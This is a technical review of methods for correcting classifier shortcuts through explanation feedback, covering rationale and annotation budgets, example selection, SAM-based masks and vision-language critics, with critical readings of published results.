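Scores on a second test set suggest that the networks still used the patches. This set has the same malignant images, but every benign image has a patch. The original network scored 93.0% on it, 4.6 points higher than on the patch-free set. After correction with the input-gradient loss, the difference was 6.1 points, so the patches were no less helpful than before. Yet input gradients now highlighted 17% of the patch area, down from 33%. The scores on the two test sets give little support to Friedrich and colleagues' view that the better maps are a sign the method is useful even without a gain in accuracy.

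### Learning from two explanations

In *Learning from Exemplary Explanations*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2023) reduced the feedback to selecting one good and one bad explanation. They wanted to avoid the annotation effort of earlier work, such as a project that collected region annotations on 3,000 chest X-rays.

Their method multiplies each X-ray by its Grad-CAM map, which leaves mainly the areas that the network considers important. It then measures the distance from this product to the good example, $d_i^{\text{good}}$, and to the bad one, $d_i^{\text{bad}}$. The explanation loss is:

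$$L_{\text{expl}} = \sum_i \max\left(d_i^{\text{good}} - d_i^{\text{bad}} + 1,\ 0\right)$$

If an image is at distance 5 from the good example and 9 from the bad one, its loss is zero. If the distances are 8 and 7, its loss is 2, and training pushes its explanation towards the good example.

Hagos and colleagues tested this on a network that sorts chest X-rays into four categories, using 3,200 training images and 800 test images. The share of the relevant region covered by the maps rose from 0.685 to 0.705, but accuracy fell from 95.0% to 91.0%, or about 32 more mistakes on the test set. For COVID cases, the score fell from 92.5% to 85.5%.

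They suggest that the original network may have relied on text and other marks in the X-rays, in which case some loss of accuracy would be expected. They also accept that the two examples may have been poor choices. The test images came from the same collection, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations. The maps improved by only 0.02, which is small enough to need a comparison with repeated runs or with two randomly chosen examples, and the paper reports neither.

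The method itself may be part of the problem. Each product includes the X-ray as well as the map, so the distance between two products partly reflects how different the patients' chests look, which training can't change.

The experiment also used more than two pieces of feedback, because the software picked the examples by comparing the maps with radiologists' existing masks. Without those masks, somebody would have to look for the best and worst maps. Viewing all 3,200 at five seconds each would take almost four and a half hours, and Hagos and colleagues recommend finding a way to shorten the list first.

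### ER-Test: choosing which texts to explain

In the most detailed study of annotation budgets, *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained the language model BigBird to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using rationales that mark the words responsible for each label. BigBird is tiny by current standards, so the results are most relevant to small, specialised classifiers.

The loss compares the importance of each word to the model with the person's rationale. If $r_t$ is 1 for a marked word and 0 for any other, and $\hat{r}_t$ is the model's importance score for that word, between 0 and 1, then the loss for a text of $n$ words is:

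$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left|\hat{r}_t - r_t\right|$$

Suppose the review is "a quietly brilliant film" and the annotator marks only "brilliant". A model with importance scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 relies mostly on "film", and its average error is 0.45. If the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the error is 0.125.

Joshi and colleagues first used all the rationales to compare six such losses, each with three ways of measuring importance. All 18 combinations scored between 93.8% and 94.9% on test reviews from the same collection, compared with 94.2% without rationales. On a separate collection of longer film reviews, they scored between 74.7% and 96.7%, compared with 89.8% without rationales. Scores on the ordinary test set were therefore almost no help in predicting which combinations would work elsewhere.

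For the budget experiment, they used the loss above, with importance measured by multiplying each input by its gradient. The training set has about 6,900 short reviews, so 5% is about 350 rationales and 15% about 1,040. They compared five ways of choosing the reviews:

- at random
- those where the original model gives the correct label the lowest probability
- those where it gives the correct label the highest probability
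- those where even the most important words have low importance scores
- those where the most important words have high scores

The fourth rule selects reviews in which the model doesn't rely strongly on any particular word. The table gives percent accuracy on the longer film reviews. For comparison, accuracy was 89.8% with no rationales and 95.5% with all of them.

| Reviews with rationales | Random | Low probability | High probability | Low importance | High importance |
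|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.4 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 96.5 | 92.0 |
| 15% | 86.2 | 83.7 | 91.3 | 95.3 | 93.5 |
| 50% | 89.8 | 76.7 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 93.7 |

Using 350 rationales chosen by the low-importance rule worked as well as using all 6,900, but using 1,040 chosen at random gave a lower score than using none. The low-probability rule, a standard way of choosing examples to label, did worst at the two larger budgets.

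The same rule did well on contrast sets, which pair film reviews with slightly edited versions that have a different meaning. The model passes only if it classifies a review and all its edited versions correctly. The pass rate was 73.9% without rationales, 76.1% with a random 5%, 81.6% with the low-importance 5% and 81.5% with all the rationales.

Results were less encouraging on functional tests, which are artificial sentences that each check one ability, such as handling negation, typing errors or changed names. The model trained on every rationale made fewer mistakes than the one trained without rationales, but no selection rule achieved this with 5, 15 or 50% of the rationales. A small set of rationales may therefore help with ordinary reviews from a new source without making the model reliable on harder constructions.

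The 5% result is promising, but it comes from only three runs per setting. Without rationales, the standard deviation on the longer reviews was 6.8 points, so the apparent harm from a random 15% could be chance. The scores for 5% and 100% are only one point apart, which is too little to conclude that 5% is better.

The training procedure makes it harder to tell why 5% often did better than 15% or 50%. At least a third of every training batch had to consist of reviews with rationales. At 5%, only 350 reviews had rationales, so each would appear six or seven times as often as usual, compared with about twice as often at 15%. Joshi and colleagues didn't train a model on the same repeated reviews without their rationales, so some of the effect may come from the repetition.

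### One word list for a whole task

Some rationales need no new annotation. For the film reviews, Joshi and colleagues combined two published lists of words that express positive or negative feelings, with about 170,000 entries in total. Software marked the listed words in each review as important and all other words as unimportant, which gave rationales for 93% of the training reviews.

These automatic rationales often worked as well as individual ones. With the loss described above, accuracy on the longer film reviews was 95.8% with the word list and 95.5% with individual rationales. The pass rate on the contrast sets was 83.5% with the list and 81.5% with individual rationales. One possible reason is that the list contains general vocabulary, while individual rationales are specific to the reviews in the training set.

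The list did less well on the functional tests, where only one of the combinations tried had a lower average failure rate than the model without rationales. This is unsurprising, because a word list marks the same words in every context. In "not good", it marks "good" as important but may leave "not" unmarked.

A list can also name words the model should ignore, much as an artifact mask does for images. Hate speech classifiers often treat a mention of a group, such as "Muslim" or "gay", as a sign of hatred. Joshi and colleagues used an existing list of such words and measured bias by how much the false positive rate differed between texts mentioning different groups. The list's effect depended on the loss. On test posts from the same forum as the training data, bias was 1.11 without the list. It fell to 0.56 with a loss that only requires the important words to rank above the unimportant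 ones, but rose to between 1.39 and 2.18 with the other four losses tried.

When a text shortcut consists of particular words, a list of those words is an obvious first choice because it covers the whole dataset at once. Such a simple method is rarely available for images, though Rieger and colleagues' colour rule for finding patches is a close equivalent.

### Rationales or more labels

An annotator could spend the same time labelling new examples instead. To compare how long each task takes, Joshi and colleagues had 178 crowd workers annotate the same 200 film reviews, with three workers for each review. On average, a label took 141 seconds, a rationale for a review with a known label took 110 seconds, and both together took 263 seconds.

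The researchers used these averages to calculate how many annotations someone could complete in each time budget, then sampled that many from the existing dataset, so nobody had to annotate for 24 or 48 hours. Each model started with 1,000 labelled reviews. In 30 minutes, an annotator could provide 16 rationales for those reviews or label 13 new ones. In 24 hours, they could provide 783 rationales or 615 labels.

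In one study, 30 minutes spent on rationales gave about the same performance on average as 24 hours spent on labels. That would make 16 rationales as useful as 615 labels, but there are several reasons to doubt such a large difference.

Thirty minutes of rationales and 24 hours of labels gave similar results on the contrast sets partly because neither improved the models much. The pass rate was 71.8% with no extra annotation, 72.2% with the rationales and 71.6% with the labels. These differences are far smaller than the standard deviations, which were between 4 and 9 points. After 48 hours, labels alone reached 77.1%, and labels with rationales reached 78.7%.

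Taking 141 seconds to decide whether a short review is positive seems very slow, since a worker can trace an object in a photograph in 79. The pay also suggests a shorter time, because workers received 25 cents per label, which corresponds to 56 seconds at the study's minimum rate of $16 an hour. The recorded times may include pauses. If a label took ten seconds, workers could produce 8,640 labels in 24 hours instead of 615, which could change the result of the comparison considerably.

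The 48-hour budget allowed time for 1,556 rationales, but only 1,000 reviews were available to explain. The contrast-set results for rationales alone are also identical at 24 and 48 hours, including the standard deviations, although the longer budget should have added 217 rationales. The paper's text nevertheless describes a significant improvement at 48 hours. These figures can't show whether rationales stop helping at larger budgets.

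On a task without a known shortcut, where new labels do teach the model something, a few rationales may be worth collecting if annotators have an hour or less. With a day or two, new labels seem to become competitive with rationales.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, make a similar comparison in money. They use Amazon's prices of 1.2 cents to label an image and 3.6 cents to mark a region, so an image with both costs 4.8 cents, four times as much as a label alone. They report that marked regions reduce the number of images needed by a factor of three to ten, and conclude that the regions are worth paying for. At those prices, however, marking regions saves money only if it reduces the number of images more than fourfold.

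The table applies those prices to pairs of results with similar accuracy. In one task, a network must classify triangles as pointing up or down, and in the other, it must distinguish simple drawings of foxes and cats by head shape.

| Task | Labels only | Cost | Labels and regions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 50 images, 72.6% | $0.60 | 10 images, 73.2% | $0.48 |
| Triangles | 200 images, 82.7% | $2.40 | 50 images, 83.9% | $2.40 |
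| Foxes and cats | 500 images, 75.4% | $6.00 | 50 images, 75.0% | $2.40 |
| Foxes and cats | 1,000 images, 83.7% | $12.00 | 300 images, 84.8% | $14.40 |

Marking regions clearly takes less annotation effort in only one row, and in the last row it takes more. The saving also depends on the training method. Tao and Shokri alternate between training the network on the labels and training an added layer to make the features of the whole image resemble those of the marked region. On the same images, the right-for-the-right-reasons loss rarely did better than training on labels alone.

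The case for marking regions is much stronger when the training data contain a shortcut. Tao and Shokri added a small square to each training drawing, on the left for foxes and on the right for cats, and tested on drawings without squares. With labels alone, accuracy was 62.0% with 50 training images and 60.1% with 1,000. More labels didn't help because every new drawing contained the same shortcut. With marked regions, accuracy was 72.9% with 50 images and 72.8% with 1,000, so marking the additional images didn't help either.

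A more realistic test used 60 photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in beak size, with a red or green square added according to the species. Marking the beaks raised accuracy from 69.8% to 87.8%. Labelling more images from the same source is unlikely to fix a known shortcut. Labelling images from the rare groups, such as malignant lesions with bandages, would help, but those images may be hard to find.

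Tao and Shokri also tried marking regions only in the rarer class. They trained the network on 90 cats and ten foxes, with no added squares, and tested it on the heads alone. Accuracy was 57.3% with labels only, 65.7% with regions marked on all 100 drawings and 64.2% with regions marked on just the ten foxes. In the triangle task, marking only the rare class gave a much smaller share of the benefit of marking both classes. Starting with the rare class seems reasonable when class sizes are very unequal, but it may not be enough.

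### Choosing by how concentrated the explanation is

In August 2026, Younesian et al. revisited the question of which examples to explain, using graph networks and planted shortcuts. Their system shows an expert a few graphs, and the expert marks the nodes that should determine each graph's label. The system then retrains the network and uses the updated explanations to choose the next few graphs.

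Two of their selection rules use the entropy of an explanation, which measures how evenly the attribution is spread. If $p_i$ is node $i$'s share of the attribution in a graph with $N$ nodes, the normalised entropy is:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i}{\log N}$$

With four nodes at 25% each, $H$ is 1. With one node at 97% and the others at 1% each, it is about 0.12. The maximum-entropy rule chooses the graphs with the most even explanations, where the network seems not to rely on any node much more than the others. The minimum-entropy rule chooses the graphs with the most concentrated explanations. The argument for the minimum-entropy rule is that networks learn simple patterns first and shortcuts are often simple, so a very concentrated explanation may be a sign of a shortcut.

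Younesian et al. compared both rules with random selection and with a standard rule that chooses the graphs whose labels the network is least sure of. They used four kinds of graph network and two datasets. In the first, coloured nodes reveal which of two classes a graph belongs to, and the expert explains 110 of 700 training graphs. In the second, which represents digit images as graphs, coloured patches reveal the digit, and the expert explains 510. The table gives accuracy without the shortcut, averaged over the four networks.

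| Feedback | Coloured nodes | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 20.1% |
| Random selection | 59.9% | 28.0% |
| Least certain label | 63.0% | 24.3% |
| Most even explanation | 58.9% | 28.7% |
| Most concentrated explanation | 59.3% | 28.3% |
| All explanations | 72.5% | 30.0% |

Younesian et al. call the most-concentrated rule the most consistent of the four. Averaged this way, both explanation-based rules are within about one point of random selection on both datasets. In individual results, the most-concentrated rule gained about six points over random selection with one network on the coloured nodes and lost about five with another on the digits. Standard deviations across five runs reached 27 points on the coloured nodes, which means few of these differences are reliable.

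The number of explanations mattered more than the rule for selecting them. On the coloured nodes, explaining every graph gave almost ten points more than the best selection rule. On the digits, 510 explanations achieved most of the improvement. Younesian et al. found that the differences between the rules largely disappeared with bigger budgets, since a large random sample includes many of the informative examples. They published results for only one budget per dataset, so their results don't show how many explanations a good rule saves.

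These results also conflict with the film-review study, where the best rule was to choose texts with no strongly important words, which is similar to choosing the most even explanations. The tasks may account for the difference. A planted colour can dominate an explanation, so concentrated explanations are a good place to look for it. The film reviews had no planted shortcut, and the rationales may have helped most where the model had not yet learned which words were relevant. For a known artifact, it seems best to start with a random sample of images that contain it and to test any cleverer rule against that sample.

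### Whether the order affects the annotator

Any selection rule also determines which explanations the annotator sees first. If the worst ones come first, the annotator might lose trust in the model and begin to "correct" explanations that are right. An earlier study found a similar effect among people who used a model's predictions but couldn't correct the model. Those who saw its mistakes first underestimated it, while those who saw correct predictions first relied on it too much and made more errors.

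Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested this with 713 participants in a task closer to explanation-guided retraining. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. There was no real classifier, so the researchers could decide when the box would be wrong.

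In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 photographs, and 60% of the boxes were correct. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for the third. All three groups saw the same photographs. In the second experiment, the change came between two sessions, and participants believed the model had been updated in between.

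In both experiments, the order had only small and inconsistent effects on the accuracy of the corrections. It slightly affected how closely people's boxes agreed with the model's within a session, but not between sessions. It had no effect on how accurate or trustworthy people said the model was. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a significant problem for this kind of feedback.

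That is reassuring for simple visual corrections, but finding a face requires no expertise. A dermatologist deciding whether the skin around a lesion is legitimate evidence is making a less clear-cut judgment, and might be more easily influenced by earlier examples. The study also didn't retrain a model on the corrections, so it didn't test whether the small differences would affect retraining.

The six-second limit is useful for budgeting because it comes from people correcting explanations. Under that limit, 40 judgements take at most four minutes. However, the participants only moved a box of fixed size, and drawing a new outline would take longer.

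The system can protect against order effects within a session at no extra annotation cost by choosing a batch by any rule and then shuffling it before showing it to the annotator. Preventing order effects between sessions would require new annotators each time, an expense that is hard to justify given these results, especially if the annotators are specialists.

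## Letting a segmentation model draw the masks

A segmentation model can outline an object in thousands of images in the time an annotator needs for one or two. Given a prompt, such as a click, a box or a short phrase, it returns a mask of whatever the prompt indicates. A person only has to choose the prompt and check the results. But the model has no information about the classification task, so the person has to decide, for example, whether it should outline the lesion or the bandage. There is little direct evidence so far that these masks can remove a shortcut.

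### Clicks, boxes and grids

The best-known model of this kind is Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Segment Anything*. A large network processes each image once, and a much smaller one then turns each click or box into a mask in about 50 milliseconds, even in a web browser. A click on a shirt could refer to the shirt or the person wearing it, so SAM can return three masks for one prompt, each with a confidence score.

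SAM can also outline everything in an image. It places a grid of 32 by 32 points over the image, treats each point as a click, and discards duplicate and doubtful masks. On Meta's photographs, this produced about 100 unlabeled masks per image. *Segment Anything without Supervision* (2024) lists the missing labels as a limitation, and adds that SAM often misses small things because its training data reflect the annotators' ideas of what counts as an object. For a skin photograph, the masks might cover the lesion, the bandage, a few hairs and a shadow, and someone would have to pick the right one.

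Clicking on the target avoids that problem but takes a few seconds per image. Professional annotators using SAM took 34 seconds per mask at first and 14 seconds once the model had improved, compared with the usual 79 seconds for a hand-drawn outline. Their time rose back to 34 seconds when they moved on to less prominent objects, and that figure may be a better estimate for artifacts such as faint ruler marks.

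One click is often not enough for an accurate mask. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with its two earlier versions on 37 datasets. With one click, the average intersection over union was 59% for the original SAM and 66% for SAM 3. With three clicks, it rose to 77% and 81%.

### From a phrase to a mask

A single text phrase can replace the clicks for a whole dataset. The original SAM had only experimental support for text, so engineers paired it with Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes. SAM then turns each box into a mask.

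Mumuni and Mumuni (2024) tested this pair in *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation*. They found suitable phrases by trial and error, and used "brown patch" for skin lesions. The detector's main fault was that it nearly always returned boxes, even for things that weren't in the image and for the meaningless phrase "lorem ipsum". These false boxes often had higher confidence scores than correct ones. Most of them covered a large part of the image, so Mumuni and Mumuni removed every box above a chosen size. The table gives Dice scores, which measure how well the masks overlapped the correct ones.

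| Target | Phrase | All boxes | Large boxes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | "brown patch" | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Lungs on chest X-rays | "dark lobe" | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Four kinds of damage on coffee leaves | "brown spot" | 0.08–0.10 | 0.68–0.95 |

Excluding the images that scored zero raises the skin-lesion average to 0.84. This implies about 7% of the masks missed the lesion completely, while most of the others were reasonably good.

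Mumuni and Mumuni also timed students who either drew masks from scratch or corrected the automatic ones. Correcting reduced the time per image from 1.1 minutes to about four seconds for the coffee leaves, but only from 2.4 minutes to 1.6 for the chest X-rays. The time saved therefore depends on how many masks need correcting, and many may need it in medical images.

SAM 3 accepts phrases directly and outlines every match. It takes 30 milliseconds per image on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor. It also deals with the detector's main fault by separately estimating the probability that the named thing is in the image, then multiplying each candidate mask's score by that probability. If a mask for "bandage" scores 0.9 but the estimated probability that the image contains a bandage is 0.1, the final score is 0.09, and a cut-off of 0.5 removes the mask.

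Carion and colleagues measured both abilities on a benchmark of everyday and specialised phrases. SAM 3 scored 0.82 at deciding whether the named thing is present, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and people scored 0.94. SAM 3 scored 66 out of 100 at outlining things that are present, and people scored 77. The overall score, which multiplies the two, was 54 for SAM 3, about 73 for people and 25 for the best earlier system.

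A person can also draw a box around one example, and SAM 3 then searches for similar objects. This raised its detection score on COCO from 59 to 77. In that test, though, the example came from the same image, so drawing a box would save little work when each image has only one bandage.

Meta's March 2026 update, *SAM 3.1*, processes videos with a moderate number of objects twice as fast. Meta doesn't report better masks for single images, so someone retraining an image classifier has little reason to prefer it.

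### From masks to a retrained classifier

For the skin-lesion classifier, the whole procedure might look like this:

1. **Choose the target.** A dermatologist decides whether to mask the lesion or the bandage, and an engineer writes a phrase for it.
2. **Try the phrase.** The engineer runs it on a few dozen images, including some that don't contain the target, and rewords it if necessary.
3. **Draw the masks.** The model processes every image.
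4. **Check a sample.** A person looks at some of the masks from each group of images and corrects or discards the bad ones.
5. **Retrain.** The masks go into a loss such as right for the right reasons, as object masks for the phrase "skin lesion" or as artifact masks for "bandage".

At 30 milliseconds per image, a segmentation model would take less than two minutes to mask the 3,600 images in Koebler and colleagues' training set. Clicking on each lesion would take 14 hours at 14 seconds per mask, and drawing the outlines by hand would take 79 hours.

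Someone first has to decide what should determine the diagnosis, once for each class or each artifact. SAM can't make this decision. It can find the edges of a lesion and of a bandage equally well, but nothing in the image indicates which of them should matter. In the skin-lesion data, one phrase covers both classes, since benign and malignant images both contain a lesion. A bandage, a ruler and a skin marker would each need their own phrase. Some decisions are harder to put into a phrase, such as how much of the skin around a lesion counts as legitimate evidence.

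Checking a random sample of masks can miss the most important mistakes. If 5% of all masks are bad, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad mask. But only ten of the 3,600 images show a malignant lesion with a bandage, and the sample would probably contain none of them. Checking all ten, plus about 20 from each of the other groups, would be better and would take about six minutes at five seconds per mask.

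If the project already has yes/no labels for whether each image contains a bandage, for example from fitting a concept direction, the engineer can prompt the segmentation model with "bandage" on only the 910 images that contain one. This prevents false masks on the other 2,690.

### Retraining with generic and learned masks

In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested SAM's masks directly. They trained classifiers on four collections of everyday photographs with five classes, using a loss that pulls the Grad-CAM map towards a mask. They compared SAM's masks with those from their own method, ALIGN, which trains a small mask-drawing network alongside the classifier, and with masks that use each pixel's brightness as its value. The table shows percent accuracy on test images from the same collection as the training images.

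| Collection | No masks | SAM | Brightness | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.61 | 85.51 | 86.90 | 86.91 |
| LabelMe | 80.31 | 77.66 | 78.79 | 80.23 |
| Caltech101 | 99.95 | 99.80 | 99.86 | 99.98 |
| SUN09 | 81.76 | 79.70 | 80.13 | 82.54 |

Accuracy was lower with SAM's masks than with no masks on all four collections, although Hong and colleagues write that SAM's masks improved performance. SAM's masks also did worse than the brightness masks, which contain no information about objects. ALIGN's masks did better than SAM's on all four collections, but their accuracy was on average only about half a point higher than with no masks.

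This result doesn't rule out SAM as a source of masks. Hong and colleagues don't state what prompt they gave it, and in one of their examples the mask for a picture of dogs mostly covers the surroundings. Prompting it with a phrase such as "dog" might have avoided that mistake. The test images also had the same kinds of background as the training images, so a classifier that stopped using the background could lose accuracy even with perfect masks. When Hong and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on another, ALIGN beat an ordinary classifier in eight of twelve cases, but this comparison didn't include SAM's masks.

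ALIGN's own masks are a poor choice for removing a shortcut, because they depend on what the classifier already uses. If $M$ is the mask and $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label, the mask-drawing network tries to bring this difference close to 1:

$$f_y(\text{image inside } M) - f_y(\text{image outside } M)$$

Suppose the skin-lesion classifier gives "benign" a probability of 0.95 from the bandage alone and 0.40 from the rest of the image. A mask of the bandage scores 0.55, and a mask of everything else scores −0.55. The network would therefore learn to mark the bandage as the relevant region, and the loss would train the classifier to keep using it. ALIGN also favours small, smooth masks, but a mask of the bandage can be both. Someone who knows that the bandage is irrelevant has to supply that information.

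Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested accurate masks in *CAMAL*. They mention SAM 3 as a cheap source of masks, but their own masks came with the datasets. They add $\beta - \alpha$ to the classification loss, where $\alpha$ is the average attribution inside the mask and $\beta$ is the average outside it. They trained six networks on each of three datasets. The table gives averages over the six networks, in percent, without and with masks.

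| Images | Overlap between attribution and mask | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 7.6 → 38.0 | 80.0 → 85.5 |
| Cats and dogs, by breed | 7.9 → 72.8 | 83.3 → 85.7 |
| Flowers, by species | 5.6 → 73.0 | 93.6 → 95.2 |

The maps changed greatly, while accuracy rose by about three points overall. Most of the gain came from networks that had done badly without masks. On the ultrasound images, ConvNeXt improved from 71.9% to 83.8%, but MaxViT, which was already the most accurate, rose only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Training took up to 73% longer.

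Hundal and colleagues also tried rough regions derived from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The overlap was only 2–13% with these regions, but accuracy was just one point lower on average than with the accurate masks, so much of the accuracy gain doesn't seem to require precise outlines. None of the three datasets had a planted shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show how well either kind of region would remove one.

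The choice of loss also matters when a model draws the masks and makes mistakes. Hundal and colleagues' loss is lowest when the attribution fills the whole mask. In the earlier example of a bird on pixels 1 and 2 with a box over pixels 1 to 4, the loss is −0.5 for a map of the bird alone and −1 for a map that includes the water. If a lesion mask includes a ruler, this loss would reward the classifier for using the ruler. Rao and colleagues' Energy loss would allow this without rewarding it, so it seems safer with automatic masks.

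### Where automatic masks fail

SAM 3 is much weaker on images unlike everyday photographs. Carion and colleagues tested it on two groups of datasets, prompting it with the datasets' own class names. Its average precision for finding the objects was 61.0 on the more ordinary group and 15.2 on RF100-VL, which covers specialised fields, including medicine and industry. After further training on ten examples, the scores rose to 71.8 and 36.5. Meta says SAM 3 struggles with terms such as "platelet" and recommends further training on a small number of annotated images.

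Describing the target's appearance may also help. Mumuni and Mumuni had some success with "dark lobe" for lungs, a phrase that doesn't require the model to have learned anatomy. But such a phrase can match the wrong thing, since a "brown patch" could be a lesion or a brown plaster.

**Thin and transparent artifacts.** The averages above are little help in judging how well SAM masks hairs, ruler marks or bubbles in the gel that doctors put on the skin. If SAM misses small objects, as *Segment Anything without Supervision* reports, these will probably be hard to mask. Even a perfect mask of a hair may be of little use if the loss relies on a coarse explanation map, such as Grad-CAM's. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, Grad-CAM on a typical network produces a map of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A hair two pixels wide fills about 6% of a cell it crosses, so a penalty on that cell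 applies mostly to the surrounding skin or lesion. Input gradients avoid this problem because they give a value for every pixel.

Transparent artifacts are also a problem because the evidence underneath them is still visible. A mask of a gel bubble over a lesion would also mark part of the lesion as irrelevant.

Some shortcuts, such as a scanner's tint or the size of a follicle, have no edges to trace, so a segmentation model can't isolate them any better than an annotator drawing masks by hand. A concept direction would suit the tint better, and counterfactuals would suit the size better.

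An annotator's mistakes vary from image to image, but a segmentation model tends to make the same mistake whenever the same situation occurs. Suppose it includes the bandage in the lesion mask whenever the two touch. Almost all of these images show benign lesions, so the faulty masks would allow the classifier to keep using the bandage in the images from which it learned the shortcut. Adding more images would only repeat the mistake.

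Repeated mistakes are easier to fix once someone notices them. Mumuni and Mumuni removed most of the false boxes by setting one size limit for each type of target. For bandages that touch a lesion, an engineer could prompt the model with a second phrase, "bandage", and subtract the result from each lesion mask.

### Colour and position rules

Some artifacts are so regular that a few lines of code can find them without a segmentation model. For example, Rieger and colleagues used a rule that searched skin-lesion images for segments with a very different colour from skin.

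What such a rule selects depends on how it measures colour difference. Suppose the skin in a photograph has red, green and blue values of (200, 150, 130), the lesion (110, 70, 50) and a blue bandage (40, 90, 200). The straight-line distance from the skin colour is 145 for the lesion and 185 for the bandage, so a threshold of 140 would select both. Hue, the position of a colour on the colour wheel, separates them much better, at 17° for the skin, 20° for the lesion and 221° for the bandage. A rule that selects everything more than 60° from the skin's hue would select the bandage but not the lesion.

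The same rule would miss a beige plaster with a hue of 26°. It could also select bluish areas inside a melanoma. Dermatologists treat these areas as a warning sign, but the penalty would discourage the classifier from using them. The rule's masks therefore need the same checks as SAM's.

Position rules are even simpler. If a scanner prints the date in the same corner of every image, one box covers it across the whole dataset. The squares that Friedrich and colleagues added to their images always appeared in a corner, so four boxes would have covered every position. This only works if all the images have the same framing. If the training software randomly crops or flips the images, it must apply the same crops and flips to the masks.

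A rule can also supply the prompt for SAM. Rieger and colleagues' rule sometimes found only part of a patch. In such cases, using the centre of the coloured region as a click might let SAM find the rest without extra annotation. For brightly coloured bandages, it makes sense to try a colour rule first and use a segmentation model for the images where the rule fails.

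## Letting a vision-language model judge the explanations

A vision-language model can use written information that a segmentation model can't, such as a description of a malignant lesion or a note that bandages are irrelevant. An engineer can write a few sentences for each class and have the model check the explanations of hundreds of images against them. In the most direct test, this raised worst-group accuracy on the skin-lesion images from 23% to 45% without anyone marking an image. But the judging model makes mistakes, some of them because it relies on shortcuts itself.

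### Attention to a phrase

The first version of this idea used CLIP, which matches images with text but doesn't write answers. In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) applied it to the waterbird problem. They gave CLIP the phrases "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird", and used Grad-CAM to map which parts of each photograph contributed to the match for each phrase. They then averaged the two maps to get the target region.

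If $V_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $g_i$ is the classifier's input gradient there, the penalty for one image is:

$$\lambda \sum_i \left| g_i\,(1 - V_i) \right|$$

This is a softer version of the right-for-the-right-reasons loss. If the map gives a bird pixel 0.9 and a water pixel 0.2, the loss penalizes the same gradient eight times as much on the water pixel.

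When the background matched the bird in 95% of the training images, worst-group accuracy was 2.9 points higher than with the next-best method. When it matched in all of them, the difference was 15 points. Petryk and colleagues also used the same training images for a different task, classifying the background, guided by phrases such as "a photo of a landscape". Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.9% to 80.2%. As in Rao and colleagues' reversed test, gains on both tasks suggest that the guidance itself mattered.

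However, Petryk and colleagues compared versions of the method using validation images with balanced backgrounds, which a real project often doesn't have. The maps are also coarse, at 7 by 7 cells, and CLIP sometimes highlighted the wrong part of the photograph. In those cases the classifier went on using the distracting evidence. CLIP struggles with longer descriptions, such as "the person in the blue shirt sitting next to the table", so it could not reliably apply a rule like "the lesion, but not the ruler across it".

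### LVLM-Aided Visual Alignment

Newer vision-language models can follow such instructions and give reasons in text. Koebler and colleagues use one in a method called LVLM-Aided Visual Alignment, where LVLM stands for "large vision-language model". It has six steps:

1. **Select.** Software picks the training images on which the classifier is most confident.
2. **Divide.** It computes an attribution map for each of them and divides the image into a few regions, according to where the attribution is concentrated.
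3. **Criticise.** A vision-language model, the critic, receives the photograph, a coloured map of the regions and an overlay of the two. The prompt also contains the correct label and a description of that class. The critic writes what each region covers and whether it is relevant.
4. **Judge.** A second prompt, usually to the same model, turns this text into a yes or no for each region. It includes a few examples of assessments with the correct verdicts.
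5. **Build the mask.** Software combines all the irrelevant regions into one mask.
6. **Retrain.** The mask goes into the right-for-the-right-reasons loss. On the medical images, each training batch mixed eight judged images with 64 ordinary ones, so that the classifier would not forget what it had already learned.

The first step measures confidence by the entropy of the classifier's output. If $p_k$ is the probability it gives to class $k$, then:

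$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

If the classifier calls an image "benign" with a probability of 0.99, the entropy is 0.06. If the probability is 0.60, the entropy is 0.67. The method keeps the images with the lowest entropy. The reasoning is the same as for Younesian et al.'s rule for concentrated explanations: shortcuts are easy to learn, so a classifier should be most confident where it can use one.

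The second step uses only positive attribution, which is evidence for the predicted class. Software divides each pixel's positive attribution by the image's total, so the values add up to 1. It then fits a chosen number of overlapping bell-shaped clusters to the pixels' positions, giving more weight to pixels with more attribution, and assigns each pixel to its most probable cluster. A cluster's weight is its share of the positive attribution. If 60% of the positive attribution lies around the bandage, the clusters there have a combined weight of about 0.6.

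Let $C_i$ be the region that contains pixel $i$, and let $R_j$ be 1 if the judge considers region $j$ irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The mask is then:

$$A_i = \sum_{j=1}^{J} R_j\,\mathbf{1}[C_i = j]$$

At each pixel, the sum equals the verdict for the region containing that pixel. If an image has seven regions and only the third covers the lesion, the mask is 0 in the third region and 1 everywhere else.

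Koebler and colleagues used seven regions per medical image and judged 256 knee X-rays and 1,024 of the 3,600 skin-lesion images. The skin lesions alone needed 7,168 verdicts, which would take a person about ten hours at five seconds each. If both prompts together used 4,000 tokens per image, the GPT-4o input for these images would have cost about $10 at the November 2025 price.

### What the verdicts achieved

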